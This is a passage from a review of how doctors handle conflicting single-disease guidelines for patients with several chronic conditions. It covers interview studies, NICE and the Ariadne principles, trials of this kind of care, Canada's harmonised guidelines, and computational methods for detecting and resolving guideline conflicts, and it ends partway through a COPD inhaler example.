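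Doctors may also overestimate how well they involve patients. *Understanding usual care for patients with multimorbidity* reports baseline data from a trial of a new way of organising care. Clinicians said they provided continuity and care plans, but patients' experiences of both varied. This is a reason to be cautious about every strategy that doctors describe in interviews.

### Reviewing the treatment and asking colleagues

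A GP who can't predict how a treatment will work out can try it and see the patient again. One GP in Sinnott's study raised a 52-year-old woman's blood pressure medicine, encouraged her to lose weight and arranged to see her in a month. The patient also wanted to cut down her antidepressant, but the GP had known her for years and suggested waiting until spring because winter was her worst season. Some GPs also tell the patient which symptoms to watch for and what to do if they appear.

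Repeat visits also give doctors more time. A standard appointment in New Zealand lasts 15 minutes, so a patient who comes four times a year gets an hour. However, most patients there pay part of the fee for each visit, which discourages them from coming back. Damarell and colleagues report that GPs commonly deal with the most pressing problems first and leave the rest for another day. They suggest this may be more a symptom of overwork than an effective way to treat people. GPs who work this way can also miss guideline conflicts, because if they deal with a patient's knee in March and her heart in June, they may never discuss the two treatments together.

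GPs also consult other people about difficult cases. Those in group practices often talked to a partner, and Sinnott found that even an informal chat helped. GPs who worked alone had fewer chances to do this, though some discussed cases at educational meetings. Many GPs in the international studies wanted pharmacists to help them review medicines, but a few doubted that pharmacists could make the final clinical decision.

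Specialists were harder to reach, and their advice didn't always resolve the conflict. One Irish GP had received recommendations from the lung, kidney and heart specialists of a 51-year-old patient with eight chronic diseases. The GP thought each recommendation followed the guidelines, but the combined treatment wasn't working. A specialist can say what is best for the kidney, but someone still has to decide how much of that benefit is worth giving up for the heart. The GPs found that other generalists were often better placed to help with that decision. Sinnott later designed a scheme in which GPs review a patient's medicines together.

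### Applying each guideline in turn

Some doctors don't rank the recommendations. Gillespie and colleagues contrast the Irish GPs, who gave one disease priority over another, with the GPs in a Dutch focus group study, who seemed to apply one guideline after another without deciding which treatment mattered most. An English GP in one of the studies Sinnott reviewed asked why a patient's asthma should be treated differently just because the patient also had heart disease and osteoporosis.

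That is a reasonable question when the treatments don't affect each other, as is often the case. Asthma and heart disease are a poor example, though, because many heart patients take beta-blockers, which can narrow the airways. A doctor who treats each condition separately will notice such a conflict only if they already know about the interaction or see a warning. This approach also tends to produce the long lists of medicines that researchers got when they added up the guidelines for a hypothetical patient.

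### Fear of blame

Doctors have legal as well as medical reasons for their choices. In Norway, regulations require them to follow guidelines, and the authorities have sometimes reviewed the work of doctors who didn't. For *Applying clinical guidelines in general practice*, Austad, Hetlevik and colleagues (2016) held group discussions with 25 Norwegian GPs. Most hoped to avoid a review, because they expected the authorities to compare their decisions with the guidelines and ignore their clinical judgement. One GP thought an inspector who read 100 patient records from any participant would probably find mistakes, since nobody could meet all the demands of every guideline.

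Some of the GPs said this fear led them to prescribe more drugs, order more X-rays and refer more patients to specialists than they thought necessary. One said that doctors never get into trouble for doing too much, even when an unnecessary test causes complications, but certainly do for doing too little. Another protected himself by keeping careful notes. When he stopped a patient's aspirin because of a stomach ulcer, he recorded that he knew the risk of a blood clot would rise.

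The same fear can keep clinicians from stopping a drug. One of Sinnott's GPs was treating an 84-year-old man who took 13 medicines, including aspirin and a statin, although he had no coronary heart disease. The GP considered stopping both, then imagined the man having a heart attack four months later and his wife asking why. If the man stayed on aspirin and had a serious bleed, his family might be less likely to blame anyone, because the GP would have changed nothing.

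Brown, Poltawski and colleagues (2022), in *Shared decision making between older people with multimorbidity and GPs*, examined this fear in separate discussions with eight GPs and eight patients in Devon, England. They call it "medicolegal vulnerability", meaning a doctor's worry about professional or legal action if a patient comes to harm. Both groups saw guidelines as protection against blame. The GPs felt exposed without that protection, partly because they often lacked the evidence to tell a patient how much risk departing from a guideline would add. A GP may then doubt whether the patient has properly consented to that risk. The GP can record little more in the notes than that they discussed it, and the GPs worried that this wouldn't stand up in a legal dispute.

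The United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework adds to the pressure by paying practices for meeting targets. One GP had no idea whether a target made sense for a patient aged 90. The Devon GPs wanted permission to tailor treatment to the individual, and seemed unaware that NICE already had a guideline on multimorbidity that supports this. The patients wanted more personal decisions but didn't expect them, because they thought the doctor would be blamed if something went wrong.

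Both studies are small, and neither measured how often doctors face legal action or a review. The Norwegian discussions may also have encouraged complaints, because the moderator, himself a GP, began each one by reading from an article that criticised the use of single-disease guidelines for patients with several diseases. But doctors can act on a fear whether or not it is realistic, and GPs in Ireland described similar worries even though they had more clinical independence. When two guidelines conflict, following one offers incomplete protection because the doctor has to break the other, though how a court would treat that is a separate legal question.

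### How much doctors differ

Few studies appear to have measured variation in the most direct way, which is to give many doctors the same vignette (a written description of a patient) in which two guidelines conflict, and count their answers. Some of the interview studies used an invented patient, but mainly to start a discussion. *Physician clinical management strategies and reasoning* surveyed hospital doctors with eight vignettes, but each described a straightforward case of one condition, such as pneumonia or asthma.

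*The health care setting rather than medical speciality impacts on physicians adherence* surveyed Swiss doctors about blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat. Guideline adherence varied more with where the doctors worked than with their specialty. The researchers suspected that GPs made little use of guidelines partly because so many of their patients had several diseases, but they didn't test this. None of the GP surveys in Gillespie and colleagues' review reached a response rate of 60%, and the doctors who reply may differ from those who don't.

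The interviews show that doctors disagree about what guidelines are for. Some GPs in Damarell and colleagues' review welcomed gaps in the evidence because these left them free to use their own judgement. Others followed guidelines for security, or because they thought doing so would produce the best results. Still others, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, largely ignored guidelines because there were too many to read. Norwegian and Dutch GPs described more pressure to comply. Gillespie and colleagues report that doctors with more years of experience worried less about following guidelines. A patient with two incompatible recommendations might therefore get different treatment from different doctors, but these studies do not show how often that happens.

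Research since 2024 has done little to fill this gap. *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity*, a 2025 research plan, proposes new interviews as part of an effort to help clinicians select and adapt conflicting recommendations, but it has no findings yet on how doctors choose.

### Good judgement or unwarranted variation

One reading of these studies is that doctors depart from guidelines because they know the patient. A Norwegian GP in Austad and colleagues' study had a patient with heart failure, lung disease and an irregular heartbeat who often went into hospital with dizziness. Each time, the cardiologists gave him a beta-blocker, as the guidelines advised, but his heart became too slow and the GP stopped the drug after he came home. The GP accepted that the drug might help the man's heart if that were his only problem, but this patient couldn't tolerate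 it. A measure of guideline adherence would count the GP's decision as a failure and the cardiologists' as a success.

"Judgement" can also be a name for habit, prejudice or lack of knowledge. A Swedish doctor in Damarell and colleagues' review said that nobody expects a person who has "smoked himself to COPD" to take treatment properly, and that this was probably why doctors didn't refer or treat such patients. That reason has nothing to do with conflicting guidelines or the patient's goals. *General practitioners' assessment and management of chronic kidney disease in older patients*, from 2024, cites earlier research in which GPs played down kidney disease and knew too little about the consequences of leaving it untreated. Those GPs could have departed from the guidelines without realising how doing so might harm their patients.

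Dropping a treatment can also do harm. *Prescribing for patients with multimorbidity* (2015), an editorial, warns that too little medicine may be as bad for patients with several diseases as too much. It cites an analysis of Scottish records as evidence that these patients go into hospital less when they take several medicines. This association doesn't prove that the medicines kept them out of hospital, but it is evidence against the assumption that a shorter list is always safer.

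Both readings are probably true of different decisions, and often of the same doctor. The most convincing examples of good judgement are those in which a GP could name the harm and saw it return with the drug, as with the beta-blocker. Whether to stop a preventive drug is much harder to judge from a doctor's own experience. One New Zealand GP had roughly halved the number of medicines prescribed to rest-home patients over a year, and said that the patients weren't dying in greater numbers. If a drug lowers a patient's yearly risk of stroke from 3% to 2%, a GP who stops it in 50 patients should expect one extra stroke every two years, which would be indistinguishable from chance. To detect the difference reliably within a year, a study would need several thousand patients in each group and a record of their outcomes, which interviews with doctors can't provide.

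## Expert guidance on treating several conditions together

Most of the doctors in these interviews had worked out their own ways of handling conflicting advice. Some guideline makers have published general guidance on making decisions for patients with any combination of conditions. Others have tried to remove contradictions between guidelines before doctors see them.

### Guidance on how to decide

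The American Geriatrics Society, a professional body for people who care for older patients, published an early set of principles in 2012. Muth, Blom and colleagues, in *Evidence supporting the best clinical management of patients with multimorbidity and polypharmacy*, list three steps for learning a patient's preferences, which seem to come from these principles. The clinician recognises that the decision depends on what the patient values, explains the likely benefits and harms, and only then asks what the patient prefers. The order matters because a woman who doesn't know that a painkiller could worsen her heart failure can't yet say whether the relief is worth it.

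NICE's *Multimorbidity* (2016), often called NG56, applies to adults of any age. It suggests its approach for only some people with two or more conditions, including those who struggle with their treatments or daily activities, are frail, often need emergency care, or have both physical and mental long-term conditions. Doctors should also use it for anyone who takes 15 or more regular medicines, and consider it for those who take 10 to 14. These thresholds identify heavy treatment better than conflicting treatment. The woman with arthritis, heart failure and kidney disease might take only five medicines, so a search based on medicine counts would miss her.

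NG56 has five steps. The doctor explains the purpose of the review, asks how the diseases and treatments affect daily life, establishes the patient's goals, reviews each treatment, and agrees a plan that names who will coordinate care. If a treatment for symptoms isn't clearly helping, the doctor and patient discuss reducing or stopping it, then check the result and restart the treatment if necessary. For preventive drugs, NICE asks doctors to consider that people who are frail or near the end of life may benefit less.

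Few of the recommendations name a drug. One exception is for bisphosphonates, which strengthen bones. After three years of treatment, the doctor should tell the patient there is no consistent evidence that three more years would help or that stopping would do harm. Doctors can act on this recommendation directly, but for other treatments NICE refers them to a database of trial results.

When NICE published the guideline, the guideline's chair, Bruce Guthrie, told the GP magazine Pulse that discussing benefits and side effects could lead to stopping treatment. John Cosgrove, a GP and council member of the Royal College of General Practitioners, replied that GPs had the right skills for this approach but found it increasingly hard to find time for it.

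### A beta-blocker for a man with asthma

The Ariadne principles offer GPs a similar process. Muth, van den Akker and colleagues (2014) developed them through a workshop with 19 participants from six countries and written comments from 24 family doctors and other experts. Their paper, *The Ariadne principles*, illustrates the process with a real patient, Mr P.

At 71, Mr P already had diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and Parkinson's disease when doctors found narrowed arteries in his heart. They widened one with a stent, but his chest pain returned ten months later and they inserted another. He now had a reason to take a beta-blocker for his heart disease, but his asthma was a reason to avoid it.

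The doctor first assesses interactions by listing every condition and treatment, then checking separately for drugs that interact with each other, drugs that worsen another disease, and diseases that affect each other. The doctor also asks about mood, memory, money and help at home, since a patient may be unable to manage a treatment that seems reasonable. For Mr P, the main concern was that the beta-blocker would worsen his asthma.

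Next, the doctor and patient set priorities. The doctor asks which outcomes the patient most wants to achieve and to avoid. Doctors should also notice their own preferences, including any that come from fear of legal trouble. Mr P wanted to live longer, provided his quality of life was good, and he was willing to take many medicines. Muth and colleagues judged that the likely benefit to his heart outweighed the risk to his lungs, and he agreed to take the drug.

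The doctor then plans the treatment around the agreed goal. Mr P's doctor told him what to do if problems appeared and arranged regular check-ups. These precautions helped four years later, when he developed a cough. The beta-blocker could have been harming his lungs, but he also had trouble swallowing, which can happen in Parkinson's disease. A lung function test ruled out the beta-blocker, and his doctors attributed the cough to Parkinson's. If they had stopped the drug without testing, he might have needlessly lost its benefit to his heart.

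The process starts again when new problems arise. By this time, Mr P was taking 14 oral drugs and two inhalers, with doses at seven times of day. A specialist unit changed his Parkinson's treatment, but one of the new drugs, amantadine, left him unable to pass urine because he also had an enlarged prostate. He needed a catheter until the doctors stopped the amantadine. He eventually went home on 12 drugs, with fewer symptoms and able to look after himself.

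The case makes the process easy to follow but also shows how much it leaves to judgement. Muth and colleagues give no figures for how much the beta-blocker would help Mr P's heart or how likely it was to harm his lungs. Another doctor could have followed the same steps and withheld the drug. Muth and colleagues accept that such patients may have no single best treatment and that a shared decision can still end badly. They also point out that setting priorities doesn't always mean treating less. Because Mr P wanted to live longer and could cope with his medicines, his doctors kept most of his treatment and were selective about adding preventive measures.

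### When a benefit outweighs a harm

Muth and colleagues use a simple model for the comparison. A treatment usually prevents a roughly constant proportion of bad events, so people at high risk gain more from it. The risk of side effects is often similar for everyone. If *B* is the patient's risk without treatment, *R* is the proportion of events that the treatment prevents, and *H* is the risk of harm, then treatment is worthwhile when

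*R* × *B* > *H*

This form assumes that the event and the side effect are equally bad. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients a year. At an 8% yearly risk of a heart attack, it prevents two heart attacks per 100 patients and causes one side effect. At a 2% risk, it prevents half a heart attack per 100 patients and still causes one side effect. The benefit and harm are equal at a 4% risk.

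A second disease can change any of these numbers. Kidney failure makes many drugs more toxic. If it raised the risk of the side effect to 3%, the break-even point would rise to 12%, and the patient with an 8% risk would be better off without the drug. A disease can also reduce a drug's benefit, as dialysis patients' kidney disease does with statins. The break-even point also depends on the patient's values. For someone who considers the side effect only half as bad as a heart attack, the original drug's break-even point would be 2%.

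Muth and colleagues acknowledge that many of these numbers are missing. In one of their examples, an NSAID for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis and heart failure, they draw no clear line between recommended and not recommended.

### Shared advice and missing tools

Several guidelines of this general kind existed by 2018. In their later review, Muth and colleagues found eight that met their standards, four on multimorbidity and four on polypharmacy. Three came from the United Kingdom, two from Germany, and one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Mexico. Together they contained 246 recommendations.

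| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Assessing interactions | 69 |
| Tailoring treatment to the person | 69 |
| Preferences and goals | 50 |
| Monitoring and follow-up | 32 |
| Identifying which patients need this care | 26 |

All eight guidelines advised tailoring treatment, seven covered assessing interactions, seven advised doctors to ask about preferences, and five covered follow-up. This is substantial agreement, but the reviewers sorted the recommendations under headings from the Ariadne principles, which two of them had helped write. Different headings might have revealed more disagreement. The agreement also rests largely on expert opinion, since only three guidelines graded their evidence, and only three involved patient representatives.

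The guidelines recommended many tools for finding problems. Doctors can measure frailty by timing a short walk, or use a checklist such as STOPP/START, which identifies unsuitable medicines and useful ones that are missing. The guidelines offered much less help with choosing between two treatments that conflict. Decision aids, which set out the options with their benefits and harms, mostly covered one disease at a time. One guideline group searched for models that predict which patients will come to harm and found many for multimorbidity but none for polypharmacy. The guidelines also included little on cognitive impairment, which can limit a patient's ability to take part in the decision.

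Researchers in Lanzhou and Geneva began work on a more structured tool in 2024. Their plan, *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity*, describes a decision graph in which clinicians answer questions about the patient and the setting, then receive instructions for choosing among the relevant guidelines. By May 2025, the team had surveyed 311 clinicians, interviewed 15 experts and published a review of 19 general multimorbidity guidelines and consensus statements. Their draft graph had 12 decision points, but only two listed factors to weigh. A panel of 20 experts had started voting on the draft, and a step would need high ratings from more than 80% of them to pass.

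The project was due to finish in June 2026. In its planned tests, health professionals judge whether the framework is usable, first with an example case and then in their daily work. The tests don't measure patients' health, so good results would show that clinicians can follow the graph, but not that it leads them to better treatments.

### Trials of this kind of care

Bower (2014) welcomed the Ariadne principles in a commentary published alongside them, *Better management of multimorbidity*, but doubted that setting goals with patients would be simple. He also questioned how to get doctors to adopt the principles and how good the evidence was. Nobody had tested the principles at that point.

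*How to Improve Healthcare for Patients with Multimorbidity and Polypharmacy* (del Cura-González, López-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) describes a later Spanish trial, MULTIPAP, which recruited 117 family doctors and 593 of their patients. The patients were 65 to 74 years old, had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five drugs. Half of the doctors gave their usual care. The others took a four-week online course on the Ariadne principles and related subjects, then held one structured interview with each patient to review the treatment and agree a plan.

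The main measure was the Medication Appropriateness Index. Assessors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each drug on ten criteria, such as dose, cost and interactions. A drug scores from 0 (fully appropriate) to 18, and a patient's total is the sum for all their drugs. After six months, the total had improved by 2.4 points more in the trained doctors' patients than in the others, and after a year by 3.4 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a total that covers at least five drugs. The two groups did not differ significantly in quality of life, side effects, use of health services or patients' sense of sharing in decisions.

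The UK's 3D trial tested regular reviews that covered patients' general health, depression and drugs. According to del Cura-González and colleagues, the trial found no significant change in quality of life, its main outcome, but patients reported a better experience of care. They also cite a 2016 Cochrane review of earlier trials in multimorbidity, which found that most interventions improved health slightly and one reduced deaths over four years.

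These results give little reason to expect that teaching doctors general principles, which they then apply in a few appointments, will make patients noticeably healthier within a year. They are weaker evidence about resolving conflicts, because only two of the index's ten criteria concern interactions and both trials averaged their results over many patients who may have had no serious conflict. The trials could easily have missed a method that greatly helped one patient in 20. The better patient experience in the 3D trial is valuable in itself, particularly when neither treatment is clearly superior.

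### Canada's agreed set of recommendations

In 2008, Canada's cardiovascular guideline groups started the Canadian Cardiovascular Harmonized National Guideline Endeavour (C-CHANGE) to settle disagreements between their guidelines in advance. At the time, doctors faced more than 400 recommendations on cardiovascular risk from different organisations, and some conflicted. For example, the diabetes guideline no longer advised routine aspirin for people without coronary disease, while the high blood pressure guideline still recommended it for patients without complications. A person with both conditions could therefore get conflicting advice.

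Eight guideline groups took part in the first edition, published in 2011. They proposed 196 recommendations and kept the 127 they considered most relevant. When several groups had covered the same point, the panel chose the version it thought most accurate, simple and useful. It then discussed every recommendation and required at least 70% agreement. The panel dropped 29 and sent nine back to the groups that wrote them, because new evidence had appeared. The remaining 89 passed a final vote.

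The panel kept the original wording of every recommendation and did not regrade the evidence, because the groups were wary of losing control over their own guidelines. When the groups disagreed, C-CHANGE could choose one group's version, omit the subject, or ask a group to reconsider, but it did not write compromises. A doctor who uses the agreed set sees a single answer, but the original guidelines may still contradict each other. A vote also shows what the panel will accept, which may not be best for a patient with both diseases.

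The 2022 edition drew on 11 groups and contained 83 recommendations. The aspirin conflict had ended by then, because the blood pressure group had withdrawn its recommendation and the diabetes group now advised against aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke. Since both groups had changed their own guidelines, new evidence probably did more to end the conflict than C-CHANGE's voting.

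Other conflicts remained, including one over systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading). The 2022 Canadian edition set a target of below 120 for people with kidney disease alone, but below 130 for people with diabetes, whether or not they also had kidney disease. An international kidney guideline from 2021 set the target at below 120 for both groups. A patient with both diseases and a systolic pressure of 125 would meet the Canadian target but miss the international one.

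C-CHANGE has since begun writing its own recommendations. Edwards, Li and colleagues (2026) present 11 recommendations for people with or at risk of both heart and brain conditions in *Prise en charge de la multimorbidité cœur–cerveau*, the French edition of C-CHANGE's latest guideline. They lowered the evidence rating for most of these because few studies had directly examined such combinations. One recommendation is a systolic target below 120 to protect cognition in people at high cardiovascular risk whose systolic reading is between 130 and 180. It covers people with kidney disease and makes no exception for diabetes, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 target.

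All 11 recommendations add something to a patient's care, such as a screening test, a vaccine, a drug or a discussion. One is to offer an SSRI to people with coronary disease and depression. Many of these patients already take aspirin, which interacts with SSRIs. A guideline that covers two diseases can therefore fill a gap in the advice but also add drug interactions for a doctor to manage.

### The number of combinations

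C-CHANGE covers a group of closely related diseases. Extending the same work to all of medicine would be far harder, according to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* (Scherer and Burgers, 2024), a ten-year report from the multimorbidity working group of the Guidelines International Network. Scherer and Burgers estimate that a guideline covering every possible combination of conditions could run to thousands of pages.

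A committee writing guidance for every combination of 20 conditions would have to cover 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At one combination a week, the pairs would take almost four years and the groups of three another 22, by which time much of the early work would be out of date. If each condition had just two grades, mild and severe, there would be 760 versions of the pairs and 9,120 of the groups of three, and few of these would have been tested in a trial.

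Doctors would also struggle to use such a guideline. Scherer and Burgers cite a simulation in which an American primary care doctor with 2,500 adult patients would need up to 27 hours a day to follow existing guidelines in full. They also report that the average guideline in one major American cancer series grew from 26 pages in 1996 to 198 in 2019. The working group sees long single-disease guidelines as a cause of overtreatment. It suggests that guidelines for multimorbidity should either focus on priority problems or set out basic principles, such as shared decisions and coordinated care.

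By this argument, guidelines cannot cover every combination of conditions, but they should still cover common and dangerous pairs. A few conditions can account for many of the conflicts, as kidney disease did in Dumbreck and colleagues' study. Two exceptions in the arthritis guideline would keep the woman with the painful knee off the wrong drug, but finding her a better one requires considering all three of her conditions together. If software can combine the separate guidelines when she arrives, nobody has to write guidance for that combination in advance.

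## Formal methods for finding and resolving conflicts

Software that combines separate guidelines for one patient has to find the recommendations that clash and then choose a plan. Finding the clashes is much easier. A program can compare "offer an NSAID" with "do not give an NSAID", check that both apply to a woman with a painful knee, and report a conflict without any other information about her. Choosing a plan requires both facts that neither guideline contains, such as what else might relieve her pain, and a decision about how much risk to her heart the relief is worth.

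Computer scientists have tried four main approaches: searching for a plan that breaks no rule, comparing what treatments do to the body, planning from the patient's goals, and weighing arguments for and against each recommendation. All four require someone to first rewrite the guidelines in a form a computer can process.

### Turning a guideline into rules

An expert can draw most guidelines as flowcharts. In 2013, Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Comorbid Diseases*, drew simplified ones for two conditions that can meet in an emergency department: high blood pressure and deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The clot flowchart has three questions:

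1. Does the patient have a history of severe bleeding? If so, place a filter in the large vein that carries blood up from the legs, to catch any clot that breaks loose.
2. If not, has the anticoagulant heparin ever caused a dangerous fall in the patient's platelets? If so, give a different anticoagulant.
3. If not, does the patient have other risk factors, such as kidney disease? The answer determines which form of heparin to give along with warfarin.

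The blood pressure flowchart separates a hypertensive urgency (extremely high pressure) from a hypertensive emergency, in which the pressure is also damaging organs. Doctors treat an urgency with tablets and an emergency with intravenous drugs.

Each route through a flowchart then becomes a logical statement. For a patient who can't take heparin, the statement is roughly:

*no severe bleeding* AND *platelets fell on heparin* AND *other anticoagulant* AND *follow-up* AND NOT *filter* AND NOT *heparin* AND NOT *warfarin*

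The encoders added the NOTs. Wilk and colleagues assume that a route rules out every treatment that appears elsewhere in the flowchart but not on that route. This is reasonable here because the treatments are substitutes. But if an encoder wrote "NOT beta-blocker" for the kidney guidelines that merely don't require a beta-blocker for heart failure, the program would report a false contradiction with the cardiology guidelines.

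### Searching for a plan that breaks no rule

Wilk and colleagues combine the two flowcharts with constraint logic programming. A solver takes a list of unknowns, such as whether to give warfarin, and looks for values that satisfy every constraint in a second list. The input is two guidelines and the available facts about the patient, and the output is either a combined plan or a report that none exists.

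The program first uses the guidelines alone to search for a plan that satisfies both. If there is none, the guidelines contradict each other directly. The program then adds a list of harmful combinations, which experts have compiled in advance, and searches again. Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues (2011) had called these inconsistencies "points of contention" in *Reconciliation of concurrently applied clinical practice guidelines using constraint logic programming*.

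Suppose the patient has a hypertensive urgency, no history of severe bleeding, and a past fall in platelets on heparin. The clot guideline recommends an anticoagulant other than heparin. But anticoagulants can cause bleeding in the brain when blood pressure is this high, so the experts' list forbids using them during a hypertensive urgency. No plan satisfies all the constraints, so the program identifies the one it can't satisfy and looks for a replacement rule that mentions the same treatment. The rule it finds replaces the anticoagulant with a filter. The program changes the clot guideline accordingly and searches for a plan again. The new plan is a filter, blood pressure tablets and a follow-up visit.

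Wilk and colleagues call this a safe therapy, but it is safe only in the sense that it breaks none of the listed rules. All three forbidden combinations in their example involve a hypertensive urgency, and none covers an emergency. If the same patient's blood pressure had already damaged an organ, the program would not flag the anticoagulant and would report the plan as safe. The list was only meant as an illustration, and a real one would be longer, but the solver cannot detect a missing entry.

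This version handles two guidelines at a time, because the number of possible changes grows exponentially as guidelines are added. It can replace or remove a drug but can't adjust a dose. In *Comprehensive mitigation framework for concurrent application of multiple clinical practice guidelines*, Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues describe a successor that uses a more expressive logic, accepts several guidelines and takes the patient's preferences into account.

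*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Comorbidity* (Fan, Lin and Tang, 2017) applies constraint logic to the same two conditions and assumes that physicians will write the constraints by hand. If a conflict remains after the program has tried every available solution, the program reports it to the physicians, who make the plan themselves.

### Comparing what treatments do

In *Inferring Recommendation Interactions in Clinical Guidelines*, Zamborlini, Hoekstra and colleagues object that constraint logic needs experts to list every conflict and its solution beforehand. They use the Transition-based Medical Recommendation model (TMR), which describes a treatment by the change it makes. Each recommendation specifies an action, a property of the patient, the property's value before and after the action, and whether to pursue or avoid that change.

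Take a patient with an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the gut, who has also had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The guideline for the attack recommends aspirin because it lowers the risk of a stroke or similar event from medium to low. The ulcer guideline advises against aspirin because it raises the risk of bleeding from low to high. The program sees one recommendation to take an action and another to avoid it, and reports a contradiction. It uses a handful of general patterns like this one:

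| Result | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Take an action; avoid the same action | Give aspirin; do not give aspirin |
| Contradiction | Seek a change; avoid the same change from another drug | Give an ACE inhibitor to lower blood pressure; avoid beta-blockers because they lower it |
| Contradiction | Seek two opposite changes | Give an ACE inhibitor to lower blood pressure; give midodrine to raise it |
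| Repetition | Take the same action for different reasons | Give aspirin for clots, for pain and for inflammation |
| Alternative | Seek the same change with different actions | Give aspirin, ibuprofen or naproxen for inflammation |

The patterns aren't specific to any disease, so the program can apply them to any number of encoded guidelines. It can also look up incompatible drugs and possible substitutes in DrugBank, a public database.

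Wilk and colleagues say that their rules are also independent of specific guidelines. This is true in that the rule about replacing an anticoagulant with a filter would work with any guideline that includes those treatments. But an expert still has to think of each harmful combination, whereas TMR can find the aspirin contradiction even if nobody has considered ulcers and strokes together.

The method's main weakness is that it counts two changes as opposite only if each one starts where the other ends. In the table's example, the ACE inhibitor takes blood pressure from normal to low and midodrine takes it from low to normal. An encoder would more naturally describe an ACE inhibitor as taking blood pressure from high to normal. The two changes would then not be exact opposites, and the program would miss the conflict. One patient in the interview studies was taking drugs to lower his blood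 pressure and another drug to raise it, so this combination does occur.

TMR could also miss the interaction in which an NSAID weakens a heart failure patient's diuretic. The patterns compare only the changes that a guideline recommends pursuing or avoiding, and neither the arthritis nor the heart failure guideline mentions the fluid retention that the NSAID causes. The program would find the problem only if DrugBank listed the two drugs as incompatible.

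Automatic comparison is still a large advantage with a long guideline, since 200 recommendations form 19,900 pairs. Zamborlini, van der Heijden and ten Teije, who applied TMR to part of the Scottish diabetes guideline, argue that nobody could check all the possible interactions in a single guideline by hand.

TMR lists contradictions, repetitions and alternatives. It can help find options for resolving a conflict but has no procedure for choosing between them. Wilk's group had made such a choice in an earlier version of the ulcer case. They listed two solutions: replace aspirin with clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots, or keep the aspirin and add a drug that protects the stomach. They chose to keep the aspirin.

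### Planning from the patient's goals

A program is more likely to find a substitute for a drug if it knows why the patient takes it. Kogan, Tu and Peleg, in *Goal-driven management of interacting clinical guidelines for multimorbidity patients*, began with the purposes of drugs and their effects on the body. Kogan, Peleg and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a goal-oriented methodology*, turned this idea into a system called GoCom.

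To use GoCom, an encoder first writes each guideline in PROforma, a language for computable guidelines, and labels each task with its goals and physiological effects. GoCom then runs the guidelines on the patient's data and builds a tree of goals for each disease. Broad goals are higher in the tree, and specific treatment goals are its leaves (Kogan, 2022). When the patient develops a new problem, an algorithm called the Controller checks for inconsistencies between the trees. It then searches the guidelines for other ways to meet the goals and presents alternative plans with explanations.

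The Controller detects two types of conflict. One guideline may start a drug while another stops that drug or its class, or two guidelines may have opposite intended effects on the body. Suppose a patient taking aspirin to prevent a stroke develops an ulcer, and the ulcer guideline calls for stopping all NSAIDs. GoCom can use a drug classification to identify aspirin as an NSAID, even if the ulcer guideline doesn't name it. Because the tree records that the aspirin is for preventing clots, the program can look for another drug that does this, such as clopidogrel. If the patient had been taking aspirin for pain, clopidogrel wouldn't relieve it, and the program should look for a painkiller instead.

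GoCom might also detect the conflict between the NSAID and the diuretic if the person encoding the guideline had labelled the NSAID with its effect on fluid. Like the other methods, it can use only the information that someone has entered.

Kogan says the algorithm tries to satisfy as many goals as possible and minimise negative effects. These two aims can conflict, and counting goals is a questionable way to compare plans. A simple count would give healing a rash the same weight as preventing a stroke. It would also favour the disease whose guideline divides its treatment into the most goals, so an encoder who split "control blood sugar" into four smaller goals could change the recommended plan even though the patient had not changed.

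GoCom has come closer to practical use than most such systems. CAPABLE's *D5.9 Final Version of Refined Backend DSS*, a technical report from a European project for people with cancer, lists it among the components that generated live advice in the project's pilot studies.

### Weighing arguments for and against

Computational argumentation assumes that the doctor will follow every recommendation unless there is a good enough objection. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) presents a three-stage method that combines argumentation with TMR, which supplies the encoded recommendations and the contradictions between them.

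1. **Build the objections.** If two recommendations contradict each other, each becomes an objection to the other. An objection based on a harm counts only if the patient has the condition that makes the harm relevant.
2. **Apply the patient's preferences.** If the patient prefers one of the two recommendations, the other can no longer defeat it. The objection turns round and counts against the less preferred one.
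3. **Assemble and rank the plans.** The program looks for sets of recommendations that contain no objections to each other and can answer every objection from outside. It keeps those that it can't enlarge. If several remain, it ranks them by the doctor's priorities among the goals, and the plan that meets the most important goal on which they differ comes first.

Čyras and Oliveira prove that every plan their method produces is free of contradictions. They also prove that if the patient ranks all the recommendations and the top-ranked ones don't contradict each other, every plan includes the top-ranked ones. They prefer their method to the richer logic in Wilk and colleagues' later framework, partly because a doctor can inspect the objections and see how a preference changed the result. They note that no procedure is guaranteed to solve every problem written in that logic. Čyras, Oliveira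 and colleagues (2021), in *Assumption-based argumentation with preferences and goals for patient-centric reasoning*, extended the approach to other undesirable interactions between recommendations.

### An example with two inhalers

Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, built this method into a hospital records system in Serbia and later tried it with lung specialists on simulated cases. They encoded parts of the 2017 guideline on COPD from the Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD). One of their examples is a man in his mid-sixties with mild COPD and heart disease. Four recommendations apply to him:

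- **Muscarinic inhaler:** offer a short-acting muscarinic antagonist, which keeps mild airway narrowing from getting worse.
- **Beta-agonist inhaler:** offer a short-acting beta-agonist, which has the same recorded effect.
- **Warning:** beta-agonists can raise the risk of an abnormal heart rhythm in people with heart disease.
- **Vaccine:** offer the pneumococcal vaccine, which lowers the risk of pneumonia in people over 64.

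TMR identifies the two inhalers as alternatives because they produce the same change. It also finds that the warning contradicts the recommendation for the beta-agonist inhaler. The vaccine doesn't interact with anything. The argumentation program then uses three rules:

1. If the doctor follows the beta-agonist recommendation, that is an objection to the warning.
2. If the doctor accepts the warning, that is an objection to the beta-agonist inhaler.
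3. If the doctor accepts the warning, and the warning objects to the beta-agonist inhaler but not to the muscarinic one, then the muscarinic inhaler joins the plan.

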